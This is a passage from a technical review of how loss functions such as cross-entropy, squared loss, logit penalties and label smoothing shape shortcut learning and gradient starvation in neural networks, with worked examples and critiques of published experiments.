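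In this regime, changing the loss cannot rescue a core feature. The task of Puli and colleagues shows why, if we add many more noise inputs. Suppose the two cues alone give example i a margin of mᵢ. The noise inputs must then supply the missing 1 − mᵢ. With d noise inputs, where d is much larger than the number of examples, the examples' noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and have a squared length of about d, so supplying this amount adds about (1 − mᵢ)²/d to the squared norm of the weights. The shortest solution therefore approximately minimizes

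Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)² + d·‖w‖²

where w contains only the weights of the two cues. This is squared loss with a weight decay of c = d. The noise inputs act as a penalty on the weights, which favours the shortcut because it is the larger cue.

With 1,000 examples and 100,000 noise inputs, the shortcut contributes about 60 times as much to the prediction as the core feature, so the classifier gets nearly every new example wrong when the shortcut points to the wrong class. The noise inputs have to add about 0.6 to the margin of an easy training example and 1.4 to that of a hard one. Since both amounts are positive and much larger than the random overlaps between the noise vectors, every example is a support vector, and cross-entropy ends at the same classifier as squared loss. With 300 inputs, squared loss solved this task and cross-entropy did not, but with 100,000 both fail.

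It is unclear how close real networks are to this regime. For 50,000 training images, the threshold is about 1.1 million inputs of equal variance. A large network has more parameters than that, but the modes of its tangent kernel differ widely in strength. An earlier result that Ardeshir and colleagues cite guarantees that the solutions coincide if the ratio of the total variance to the largest single variance is large enough compared with n log n. So one very strong direction, such as a prominent shortcut, can greatly increase the number of inputs needed for the guarantee.

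### Old features while learning new classes

Saturation can also protect features. In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another and often loses features from the earlier ones. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) analyse how this forgetting depends on the loss function. They model a feature as a direction in the activations of one layer, from which the network computes an output for each class. After learning one set of classes, the network trains only on examples of new ones. Every new example has a target of zero for each old class, so training pushes the old classes' outputs down and changes the features those outputs depend on.

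This push is proportional to the old class's raw logit under squared loss, and to its predicted probability under cross-entropy. Suppose an old class has a logit of 1 on a new example and the correct new class has a logit of 6. Squared loss pushes the old output down with a weight of 1, however confident the network is in the new class. With cross-entropy, the weight is about 0.007 if there are no other classes. Cross-entropy therefore barely changes the old features once the network recognizes the new classes confidently.

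Masip and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy "may offer a milder form of feature forgetting", provided that the network can separate the classes well and is confident about the new ones. That condition often fails at the start of a new task, when the network has not yet learned the new classes. It may then assign their examples to old classes with high probability, which makes cross-entropy push hard against the old features. Squared loss stops pushing once the old logits reach zero on the new examples. Which loss erodes the old features more over a whole task depends on how quickly the network learns the new classes. Masip and colleagues derived this difference mathematically and left an experimental comparison of the losses to future work.

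## What does penalizing large logits change?

A penalty on large logits keeps margins finite, as squared loss does, but leaves cross-entropy in place. *Gradient Starvation* proposed this penalty as a remedy and called it "spectral decoupling". With labels of ±1 the squared logit equals the squared margin, so the loss on one example becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)m²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient weight is now g(m) − λm, where g(m) = 1/(1 + e^m) is the cross-entropy weight. It reaches zero where λm(1 + e^m) = 1, which gives a preferred margin of about 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and 3.4 for λ = 0.01. A penalty ten times weaker only doubles the preferred margin, because cross-entropy's own push falls exponentially.

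| Margin | Cross-entropy | With penalty, λ = 0.01 | With penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.043 | −0.49 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.10 | −1.00 |

At every positive margin, penalizing large logits makes the push towards a larger margin weaker than under plain cross-entropy. Beyond the margin that minimizes the penalized loss, the push reverses and training reduces the margin. The penalty therefore does not restore the gradient lost to saturation.

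Pezeshki and colleagues give an informal reason why penalizing large logits should still help. Partway through training, a network can lower the loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. More confidence in the old feature also raises the margins of all the other examples that contain it, which increases the penalty. Learning the new feature therefore adds less to the penalty.

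The argument holds only if the two features occur in different examples, or at least to different degrees. If every example has the signed features (2, 1), all margins stay equal, and a linear model follows the same path under the penalized loss as under cross-entropy. With the penalty, training stops at a margin of 1.6 with the same 4:1 split. In the diagonal linear network, the penalty with λ = 0.1 would leave the secondary feature with a 5% share, the same share as stopping cross-entropy at a margin of 1.6.

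### Feature strengths drop out of the optimum

The formal argument returns to the linearized network, where mᵢ = Σⱼ Uᵢⱼzⱼ. Because the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared margins and the squared responses have the same sum, and the total loss is

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σⱼ zⱼ²

With weight decay, the last sum was Σⱼ zⱼ²/sⱼ², which penalized a given response less for a strong mode. Penalizing the logits instead removes the strengths sⱼ from the objective. Strengthening mode 1 then cannot change the best response to mode 2, so dz₂*/d(s₁²) is zero and starvation, as the theory defines it, disappears.

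The same cancellation shows up in the equation for the remaining gradient weights αᵢ. Under weight decay, each example had to satisfy log((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) = (1/c) Σₖ Qᵢₖαₖ, where the coupling matrix Q = U S² Uᵀ tied the examples together. The logit penalty contributes a factor S^(−2) that cancels the S² and leaves U Uᵀ. If the network can fit any set of margins, which takes at least as many parameters as examples, U Uᵀ is the identity matrix and the equation becomes

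log((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) = αᵢ/λ

Each example now has its own equation, and these equations are identical, so all examples end up with the same α and the same preferred margin. With fewer parameters than examples, U Uᵀ still links the examples, but the strengths still don't appear in the equations.

In the earlier numerical example, the secondary response fell from 0.53 to 0.36 under weight decay. With the logit penalty, it is 0.33 at every dominant strength for λ = 0.1, and 0.67 for λ = 0.01. The penalty keeps it at 14% of the dominant response throughout, but the absolute size of the secondary response depends on λ and can be smaller than under weight decay.

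Ordinary training does not decouple in the same way. It changes the responses at the rate

dzⱼ/dt = sⱼ² (Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ g(mᵢ) − λzⱼ)

The weights g(mᵢ) still depend on every response, and the factor sⱼ² still makes strong modes grow faster at first. Close to the optimum, all margins are nearly equal, so g has the same slope for every example and the modes separate. Their rates are still proportional to sⱼ², as under squared loss, so a mode of strength 0.1 closes its remaining gap 3,600 times as slowly as one of strength 6. A run that stops early can therefore miss weak features with or without the penalty. The paper describes decoupled learning dynamics, but its derivation shows this for gradient ascent on the αᵢ, which has only its end point in common with training. The web page *Gradient Starvation* says more carefully that the penalty decouples the fixed points.

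### Equal margins as the explanation

Puli and colleagues explain the penalty's success differently. A shortcut that is right on most examples and wrong on a few gives the two groups different margins. Plain cross-entropy still falls when margins are unequal, as long as they all keep growing. A loss that is lowest at a particular margin penalizes both groups, because the easy examples exceed that margin and the hard ones fall short of it. Any classifier that gives every example the same margin avoids both penalties.

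The two explanations describe the same classifier at the optimum of a sufficiently flexible model, because decoupling the examples makes their margins equal. The explanations differ in which data they cover and in their predictions about the features.

The second small dataset from the discussion of tails shows the effect. In it, 95% of the examples have signed features (1, 1) and 5% have (−1, 1). Equal margins require zero weight on the shortcut. Cross-entropy also approaches that direction, but slowly. After 100 units of training, the shortcut's weight is still 41% of the core feature's. With the logit penalty at λ = 0.1, that ratio is 4% and continues falling to zero.

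However, equal margins are not always desirable. In the first small dataset, with signed features (3, 1) and (1, 0), they give the helpful secondary feature a negative weight, as squared loss did. This happens at the penalized optimum for every positive λ.

Theorem 2 of Puli and colleagues applies the idea to their linear task, assuming that each example has fewer inputs than there are training examples. If a linear classifier gives every training example the same positive margin b, then with probability 1 its weight is b on the core feature and zero on the shortcut and all the noise inputs.

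Each input's signed values on the n examples form a column of numbers. The core feature's column is all ones, the shortcut's mixes values of 10 and −10, and the noise columns are random. Because there are more examples than inputs (n > d), these d columns are almost always linearly independent, so only one combination of them can produce the constant column b. The core feature alone, with weight b, already does. The penalized loss is lowest when every example's margin is b, so minimizing it must find the classifier that uses only the core feature.

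With more inputs than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, and the theorem no longer determines which one is learned. Gradient descent from zero then converges to the shortest one, which points in the same direction as the squared-loss solution. In the version of the task with 100,000 noise inputs, that solution relied almost entirely on the shortcut, and no choice of λ would change this. The theory of decoupled modes applies perfectly in that case, and starvation by its definition is zero, but the classifier still follows the shortcut.

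Puli and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between equal-margin classifiers matters for large networks, and they rely on experiments for that case. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units learned a version of the task with 100 inputs and 3,000 examples. It reached 100% test accuracy with the penalty but stayed below 50% under cross-entropy for 40,000 passes through the data. The network has more parameters than examples, so the theorem does not cover it, though the data still have fewer inputs than examples.

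They also built three other losses with a preferred margin, which they group with the logit penalty under the name "margin control":

- **σ-damp** feeds cross-entropy the margin multiplied by 1 − σ(m/T), where σ is the logistic function and T a temperature. The product rises until m is about 1.28T and then falls, so the loss is lowest there. For very large margins the product tends to zero, so the pull back fades away.
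- **σ-stitch** is ordinary cross-entropy up to a threshold u. Beyond it, the loss at margin m equals the cross-entropy at 2u − m, so the curve is a mirror image and the pull back grows towards 1.
- **marg-log** adds λ·log(1 + m²). This penalty grows much more slowly than the squared one. With λ = 0.1 the preferred margin is about 2.65.

All three did about as well as the squared penalty on the linear task and the small network. This result fits the equal-margins account better than the decoupling account, because the algebra that removes the strengths works only for a squared penalty.

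If the equal-margins account is right, the two-moons experiment may not separate saturation from a general preference for strong features. When Pezeshki and colleagues added the penalty, leaving the data and the network unchanged, the network again learned a curved boundary. But an almost linear function whose boundary passes close to the points gives nearby points small margins and distant points large ones, and this inequality raises the penalized loss even when every point is on the correct side. The curve may have returned because using vertical position reduces the new loss, rather than because the old loss had been suppressing the curve.

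### A strong penalty amounts to squared loss

When λ is large, the preferred margin is close to zero. Near zero, cross-entropy is almost a straight line, log(1 + e^(−m)) ≈ log 2 − m/2. Apart from constants, the loss on each example is then

−m/2 + (λ/2)m² = (λ/2)(m − 1/(2λ))² − 1/(8λ)

This is squared loss with a target of 1/(2λ) instead of 1. In a linear model, a smaller target shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the model predicts the same classes as with a target of 1. The approximation is already good at λ = 1, where the preferred margin is 0.40. At that margin, the gradient weight of cross-entropy has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.40.

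In a linear network, as λ goes to infinity, the ratio between the weights on any two learned directions approaches the ratio under squared loss (Lim and colleagues, Corollary 3.3). Adding the penalty to squared loss changes only the scale, because ½(1 − m)² + (λ/2)m² is again a squared loss, with target 1/(1 + λ).

They checked both results on four clusters of points in the plane, using a small nonlinear network and penalties of λ = 0.1 and 1.0. The penalty left the decision boundary in place under squared loss but moved it under cross-entropy, and at λ = 1.0 the cross-entropy boundary matched the squared-loss one.

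A heavily penalized network therefore has the same weaknesses as one trained with squared loss, including a preference for large clusters and consistent shortcuts. Lim and colleagues conclude that controlling margins cannot remove shortcut learning in general. The corollary describes a limit, so it has little bearing on the weaker penalties that people use in practice. For those, the outcome depends on whether the model can equalize the margins. If it can, a linear model trained from zero reaches the same direction for every λ. If it cannot, λ moves the solution between the cross-entropy and squared-loss solutions.

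### Coloured digits

*Gradient Starvation* includes experiments on a harder version of the coloured-digit task. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label for 90% of the digits in one half of the training data, 80% in the other half, and only 10% in the test data.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
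| Cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Cross-entropy with logit penalty | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Cross-entropy on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization compares several training sets and looks for features that work equally well in all of them. The penalty on large logits matched that method's performance when the two training sets were merged into one.

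Pezeshki and colleagues tested what the networks had learned using grey digits, coloured digits, blank grey images and blank coloured images. On the blank coloured images, the ordinary and penalized networks both scored 9.4%, which is what a network gets if it classifies by colour nearly every time. The network trained with invariant risk minimization scored 49.6%, so it did not use colour. The penalized network had therefore learned the shortcut as well as the ordinary one, but its predictions were less certain. Their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.41 on these images, compared with zero for the ordinary network. When the coloured images also contained a digit, the penalized network usually classified by the digit and scored 67.2%, compared with 23.9% for the ordinary one.

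An entropy of 0.41 corresponds to a confidence of about 86%, if the measure uses natural logarithms. This is close to the 85% of merged training examples in which colour is right. But a network that weighted both cues by their reliability would still follow colour whenever the two disagree, because shape is right only 75% of the time. The penalized network follows shape instead, and its training accuracy is well below the 85% that colour alone would give. Learning both features does not explain this result by itself, because something must also make the network give shape more weight than the training data justify.

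Tuning is a likely candidate. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings based on accuracy in the test environment, as they did for every method in the comparison. The web page *Gradient Starvation* calls this "indeed cheating" and treats the result only as a probe. They also used the search to choose when to switch on the penalty, which was step 450. Ordinary overfitting began at that step, so they suggest that one could perhaps find it without the test data, but they did not report a run tuned that way.

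They also trained a four-layer network on small photographs and attacked it with tiny disturbances designed to change its answer. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 30.1% to 67.7% and left accuracy on normal images at about 93%. On the harder CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy under attack from 14.3% to 24.9%. The penalty made the networks less sensitive to small disturbances, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they used more features. They also chose λ partly by accuracy under attack, as before.

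### Blond hair and the choice of targets

On the hair-colour task from CelebA, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group distributionally robust optimization, which uses group labels during training, reached 87.8% on the worst group.

For this task, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the simple penalty with (λ/2)(f − γ)², which pulls the logit f towards a target γ instead of zero. They tuned λ and γ separately for each class to get the best worst-group accuracy. They settled on λ = 0.088 and γ = 0.44 for dark hair, and λ = 0.012 and γ = 2.5 for blond hair.

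If a positive logit means blond, as in the paper's written loss, both targets lie on the blond side. The loss is lowest at a logit of about −1.5 for a dark-haired face and +4.0 for a blond one. A face halfway between would get +1.2 and count as blond. This shift helps with blond faces that the network would otherwise misclassify, even if it still uses exactly the same features. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting for the small number of blond faces in the training data. A comparison with cross-entropy, with its decision threshold tuned in the same way, would have separated this correction from any change in the features learned.

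The baseline was also weak. When Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for plain cross-entropy on the same task, it reached 72.8%, though only two of the eight combinations they tried got above 60%. They suggest that a large learning rate and strong weight decay imitate margin control by keeping margins from growing. Consistent with this explanation, their best cross-entropy network had similar losses of about 0.4 on the examples where the shortcut worked and where it failed, but they compared loss curves and did not change the margins directly.

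### Three datasets, with and without group labels

Puli and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, using Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments (a collection of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic"). All the networks started from pre-trained weights. The competing methods were Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast uses one network to guess the groups, then trains a second to represent examples of the same class similarly.

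The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs. The number before each slash comes from tuning on validation data with group labels, and the number after it comes from tuning without group labels, on average accuracy with both classes weighted equally.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
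| Just Train Twice | 75.2 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 71.7 | 69.9 / 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 / 67.8 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 68.8 / 61.4 |
| Logit penalty | 81.4 / 70.3 | 80.5 / 78.7 | 69.9 / 67.8 |
| marg-log | 82.8 / 74.2 | 78.2 / 77.9 | 68.4 / 66.8 |
| σ-damp | 79.4 / 70.8 | 78.6 / 74.8 | 69.6 / 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 81.1 / 76.7 | 75.9 / 74.5 | 67.8 / 66.0 |

Every margin-control loss beat cross-entropy on every dataset under both kinds of tuning. The numbers after the slashes matter more, because people who train networks seldom know the groups. By those numbers, the logit penalty gains between 7 and 13 points, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the 43 points in the original CelebA comparison.

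Some of the improvement may still come from how the comparison was set up. The margin-control losses had separate settings for each class, which allowed them to favour the rarer class, and plain cross-entropy had no such settings. On the image datasets, a full search for the logit penalty would cover 96 combinations of settings, compared with 8 for cross-entropy. Each method was run twice, and cross-entropy had a standard deviation of 9.4 points on CelebA, so a larger search has more chances to find a lucky result.

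But margin control was less sensitive to the optimizer's settings. Each of these losses stayed above 70% on CelebA for all eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay, once its own settings had been tuned for that combination. Margin control also takes no longer than ordinary training. A pass through CelebA took about 20 minutes, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice and 180 for Correct-n-Contrast.

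Lim and colleagues compared losses on images and included the simple penalty, with λ = 0.1 and no per-class targets. Its average test accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and their coloured digits was about the same as that of plain cross-entropy and squared loss. These averages do not directly contradict the worst-group gains, but they do not show how much of those gains the simple penalty would have produced.

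### Medical images from other hospitals

In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021), Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues tested the penalty independently of its inventors. They trained networks to find cancer in images of prostate tissue and planted a shortcut by cutting 16 small squares out of some images. In training, the squares appeared in 25% of the benign images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test data, they appeared in all the cancerous images and none of the benign ones.

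The simple penalty did not help. The version with four tuned numbers raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%, close to the 87.5% reached by networks trained with squares that carried no information. But Pohjonen and colleagues tuned those numbers on the test data, and small changes to them significantly lowered accuracy.

The tuned targets were 1.83 for benign images and 2.61 for cancerous ones. Both lie on the cancerous side, just as both CelebA targets lay on the blond side. The preferred logits work out to about −1 for benign tissue and +6 for cancer. In this test the shortcut makes the network overlook cancers, so a general shift towards "cancer" would raise accuracy whether or not the network had learned more about tissue. The share of cancers the networks found rose from 52.3% to 71.5%. Maps of the image regions that influenced decisions did not differ noticeably between networks with and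 without the penalty.

The simple penalty did better where there was no planted shortcut. With λ = 0.01, chosen on validation data, it raised accuracy by 0.35 points on test images from the same scanner and hospital as the training data, and by 9.5 points on images from a hospital in another country. Differences in staining explain much of the larger gain. When Pohjonen and colleagues adjusted the foreign images to match the colours of the training data, the networks without the penalty improved by 7.5 points but remained behind. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalized networks had no weight decay and the others did.

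In an artificial robustness test, the penalty improved results by up to 12.4 points on heavily blurred images, which were absent from the training data. It made no difference when the haematoxylin stain, which colours cell nuclei, was faded. The penalty may help with blur because the network uses more features, or only because the network produces less extreme outputs on unfamiliar images.

The last experiment used a shortcut that occurs in real data. Networks learned to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays, first from positive and negative images from the same hospitals, and then with many more negative images added, most of them from one hospital in Valencia. In the larger set, a network can do well just by recognizing where an image comes from. Pohjonen and colleagues tested the networks on images from other sources and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and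 1 for a perfect ranking of patients. Adding the images lowered this area by about 0.07 both with and without the penalty, even though the training set grew more than tenfold. They concluded that the penalty had not prevented the shortcut, and advised removing any obvious shortcuts from the training data.

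## Do label smoothing and other soft labels keep more features in use?

Label smoothing gives cross-entropy a preferred margin by changing the labels instead of adding a penalty. With two classes and smoothing strength α, the target probability of the correct class drops from 1 to 1 − α/2, and the wrong class gets the remaining α/2. If p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, the loss becomes

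−(1 − α/2) log p − (α/2) log(1 − p) = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (α/2)m

Label smoothing therefore amounts to cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the margin, whereas the logit penalty grows with the margin's square. The gradient weight is

g(m) = (1 − α/2) − p

which is the cross-entropy weight, 1 − p, minus the constant α/2. It reaches zero at m = log((2 − α)/α), or about 2.94 for α = 0.1, and is negative at larger margins.

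| Margin | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | Logit penalty, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.043 | −0.043 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.050 | −0.10 |
| 20 | almost 0 | −0.050 | −0.20 |

When margins are near the value that minimizes the smoothed loss, examples below that value produce gradients that increase the margin, and examples above it produce gradients that decrease it. These gradients roughly cancel for a feature that raises all margins equally, but not for one that raises low margins more than high ones. Such a feature keeps receiving gradient until the margins are as even as the model can make them. If the margins are equal from the start, smoothing changes only the margin at which learning stops, as the logit penalty does.

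Label smoothing weakens starvation as *Gradient Starvation* defines it. In the numerical example with weight decay, tripling the dominant feature's strength lowers the secondary response by about a third under cross-entropy, but by only about 6%, from 0.43 to 0.40, under smoothing with α = 0.1. Smoothing also helps on the small dataset where a shortcut fails on 5% of the examples. After 100 units of training, the shortcut's weight is 22% of the core feature's and still falling towards zero, compared with 41% under cross-entropy.

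With K classes and smoothing strength α, label smoothing minimizes the loss when the correct logit exceeds each wrong one by log(1 + K(1 − α)/α). For α = 0.1, this is 2.94 with two classes and 9.1 with 1,000. Smoothing keeps gradients from vanishing too early on over-confident examples, as *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) argues, but the gradient on those examples pushes the correct logit back down.

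### A preference for cues that vary little

A loss that rewards similar margins across examples should favour cues that look the same in every example of a class. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove this for linear classifiers with two classes. They divide the input into a low-variance feature, such as a fixed background, and a high-variance feature, such as the object in front of it. Each feature may consist of several numbers, and its variance is calculated from their signed values.

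The theorem on label smoothing mainly assumes that the low-variance feature's average signed value is not zero and that the high-variance feature varies by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Then the weight that any minimizer of the smoothed loss gives to the high-variance feature shrinks to zero as the variance of the low-variance feature does. The result holds even if the low-variance feature is very faint, because the classifier can make up for that by putting a large weight on it.

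The proof uses the curvature of the loss. When margins vary, the average of a curved loss is higher than the loss at the mean margin, by an amount roughly proportional to the variance of the margins. A classifier that uses only the low-variance feature can place the mean margin exactly where the loss is lowest, and its excess loss approaches zero as the feature's variance does. A classifier with weight ε on the high-variance feature has an excess loss of at least a constant times ε², so it cannot be the minimizer. The argument fails for plain cross-entropy because no finite margin minimizes it and it is almost flat at large margins, so a classifier can make the loss from the spread negligible by increasing all its weights.

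By contrast, Chidambaram and Ge prove that cross-entropy with weight decay puts at least half of the squared weight norm on the high-variance feature. This result requires a different assumption, that for every direction within the low-variance feature, some direction of the same length within the high-variance feature gives a larger margin on every example. (Applying this to a direction and its reverse and adding the two inequalities shows that the high-variance feature can separate the classes by itself.) If the low-variance feature had more than half of the squared norm, the classifier could move some of its weight to the high-variance feature without changing the total norm, and the margins would grow. The same bound holds for the maximum-margin solution.

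Chidambaram and Ge extend the label-smoothing theorem to Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two examples and averages their labels in the same proportions. They also prove a weaker result that holds for any model and any number of classes. The smoothed loss exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times the variance of the model's predictions within each class. This result doesn't determine which features a deep network will use, because a nonlinear network can turn a highly variable cue into a nearly constant output, whereas a linear classifier passes a feature's variation on to its output.

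### An altered pixel and a faint background

To test the theory, Chidambaram and Ge trained logistic regression to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 and apples from aquarium fish in CIFAR-100. In each training image, they replaced the red value of the top-left pixel with +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and left the test images unchanged. They tried 20 strengths each of label smoothing, Mixup and weight decay. Test error was high at every strength of smoothing and Mixup, but much lower at every nonzero strength of weight decay.

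The ranges of strengths started at zero, which is plain cross-entropy, so plain cross-entropy was among the settings that did badly. The experiment shows that smoothing fails to remove this shortcut, but it doesn't show that smoothing makes a classifier trained with cross-entropy rely on the shortcut more.

Weight decay works here because the altered value is small. To produce a margin of 2.94 by itself, it would need a weight of about 29, which would add about 870 to the squared norm that weight decay penalizes. Thousands of other inputs are about ten times as large, so they need only about a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the margin.

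The smoothed classifiers may not have reached the theorem's solution. Chidambaram and Ge used the optimizer Adam, which typically moves a weight by up to about the learning rate in each step, even when the gradient is tiny. On the CIFAR-10 images, 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.005 could bring the weight on the altered input to about 10. That would add about 1 to a training margin, well short of 2.94. In the unaltered test images, the same input is typically about 1 in size, so it could shift the logit by about 10 in a direction largely unrelated to the class. The result also held when the altered value was only 0.00001, too small to affect the training predictions much. Much of the test error may therefore come from a large weight on an input that is much bigger at test time than in training.

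The second experiment avoids this change of scale. Chidambaram and Ge gave each class of handwritten digits its own faint background colour and reassigned the colours among the classes in the test images. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. Test error was again high at every strength of smoothing and Mixup, and much lower with any nonzero weight decay. They note that weight decay succeeds only if the colours are faint, while smoothing and Mixup fail either way. Weight decay did little to help in the linear task of Puli and colleagues, where the shortcut is instead ten times as large as the core feature.

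### When even margins help and when they hurt

These failures are compatible with the success of logit penalties, which also reward even margins, because the tasks differ in which cue varies least. In the task of Puli and colleagues, only the core feature can make the margins even. In the altered photographs, the pixel has the same signed value in every example and everything else in the image varies, so even margins require the classifier to rely on the pixel. The proof for label smoothing also applies to the logit penalty, which has a preferred margin and a curved loss too, so the logit penalty's minimizer would also use the altered pixel.

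Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how often the shortcut fails. Suppose a core feature's signed value is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and an independent shortcut has a signed value of 1 where it agrees with the label and −1 where it does not. Near its minimum, the smoothed loss behaves approximately like squared loss, for which a cue's share of the average prediction is proportional to its squared mean divided by its variance. The shortcut's share is then as follows:

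| Examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label | Shortcut's share of the average prediction |
|---|---|
| 90% | 13% |
| 95% | 26% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% |

Waterbirds and CelebA contain training images in which the shortcut fails, so the shortcut varies within a class. This helps explain why logit penalties improved worst-group accuracy on those datasets. Without such images, a loss with a preferred margin does not favor the core feature, and it discourages use of the core feature if that feature varies more than the shortcut.

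Training may stop before this preference has much effect. Near a margin of 2.94, the gradient weight under label smoothing changes by about 0.05 per unit of margin, compared with 1 for squared loss. So the prediction's gradual shift to a faint but consistent shortcut in the earlier squared-loss example would take roughly 20 times as long under label smoothing.

### Less variation inside each class

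Experiments on large image collections show the same preference in the networks' representations. In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet and measured how much its last-layer features varied between images of the same class. To test how useful the features were for another task, they also trained a linear classifier on them to recognize the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

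| Training method | ImageNet accuracy | Spread within classes | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.4% | 0.331 | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 76.9% | 0.254 | 74.6% |
| Logit penalty | 76.7% | 0.314 | 72.4% |
| MaxSup | 77.7% | 0.300 | 81.0% |

Label smoothing slightly improved accuracy on the original task but made the features less useful for another task, CIFAR-10, as Kornblith and colleagues had also found. The logit penalty reduced the spread less than label smoothing did but lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more, so spread alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. These results are evidence against the idea that a preferred margin generally makes a network learn more features. But CIFAR-10 accuracy measures which features another classifier can recover from the last layer, not which ones the network uses for its own predictions.

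Zhou and colleagues argue that part of label smoothing's penalty is harmful. With several classes, smoothing adds to the cross-entropy loss α times the gap between the correct logit and the average logit. On a misclassified example, this term pushes the correct logit down even though a wrong one is already larger, which they call "error amplification". Their alternative, MaxSup, penalizes the largest logit instead, whichever class it belongs to. "Amplification" describes only the penalty's effect, since with ordinary values of α the full smoothed loss still raises the correct logit on every misclassified example, though less strongly than cross-entropy does.

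MaxSup's features transferred almost as well as those from cross-entropy, but its predictions were no more robust. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, such as blur, the error rates were 35.4% for cross-entropy, 35.9% for label smoothing and 36.2% for MaxSup, and these differences are within the variation between runs. Comparing worst-group accuracy on data with a known shortcut would test more directly whether smoothing changes the features a network relies on.

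Losing variation within a class can also be an advantage. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) shows that smoothing leads a sufficiently flexible model to keep only the information about the input that it needs to predict the label, provided that no input occurs with two different labels. In Kudo's experiments, smoothing made models less sensitive to factors unrelated to the label and to redundant factors, which add nothing once another factor is known. For example, when a model classifies cows and camels, the background is redundant once the animal's shape is known. But if the background matches the animal in every training image, the shape is equally redundant once the background is known, so discarding redundant information doesn't favor keeping the shape over the background.

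A network can lose useful detail during training with either cross-entropy or label smoothing. In *Preserving Fine-Grain Feature Information in Classification via Entropic Regularization*, Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022) trained a network on photographs to decide only whether a person was older or younger than 36. Throughout training, they measured how precisely they could recover the person's exact age from the network's features. With both losses, the error in the estimated age fell at first, then rose while classification accuracy stayed stable. Their analysis of the gradients suggests that label smoothing encourages more varied features, but only among those that distinguish one class from another. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards varied features reduced the error further and kept it low.

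### One sufficient feature per class

Uniform smoothing gives every example of a class the same target. Another way to soften labels is to use the predictions of a trained model, which differ from image to image. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, developed a theory of why training on these predictions can lead a network to learn features it would otherwise miss. They call their data "multi-view" because each class has several features, any of which is enough to recognize it. A car, for example, usually shows its headlights, wheels and windows, but from some angles one of these is hidden.

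In the simplest version, class 1 has features v₁ and v₂, and class 2 has v₃ and v₄. In each class, 80% of examples contain both of the class's features, 10% contain only the first, and 10% only the second. Every example also contains a feature from the other class at one tenth the strength.

A network trained with cross-entropy quickly learns one feature for each class, say v₁ and v₃. It then classifies 90% of the training examples correctly with large margins, so they contribute almost no gradient. The remaining 10% still have large gradient weights, but there are too few of them for the network to learn the missing features. The network instead memorizes these examples from their noise and reaches 100% training accuracy, but only 90% test accuracy.

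The formal theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and many classes, each with two features. If a small fraction μ of examples lack a strong version of one feature, the trained network makes no training errors, but its test error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. It learns only one of the two features for almost every class, and it fails on examples where only the other is strong. The result still holds with mild weight decay.

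In this theory, the first feature's lead comes from a small advantage in the random starting weights, not from saturation. This advantage compounds, much like the early lead in the diagonal linear network, because the hidden units respond only weakly to small inputs. Saturation then prevents the second feature from catching up, because most of the examples that contain it are already classified correctly and, as Microsoft's *Three mysteries in deep learning* puts it, "essentially provide no gradient". The theorems do not compare cross-entropy with other losses. Squared loss also provides no gradient once the margins reach 1, so the network might fail to learn the second feature under that loss too.

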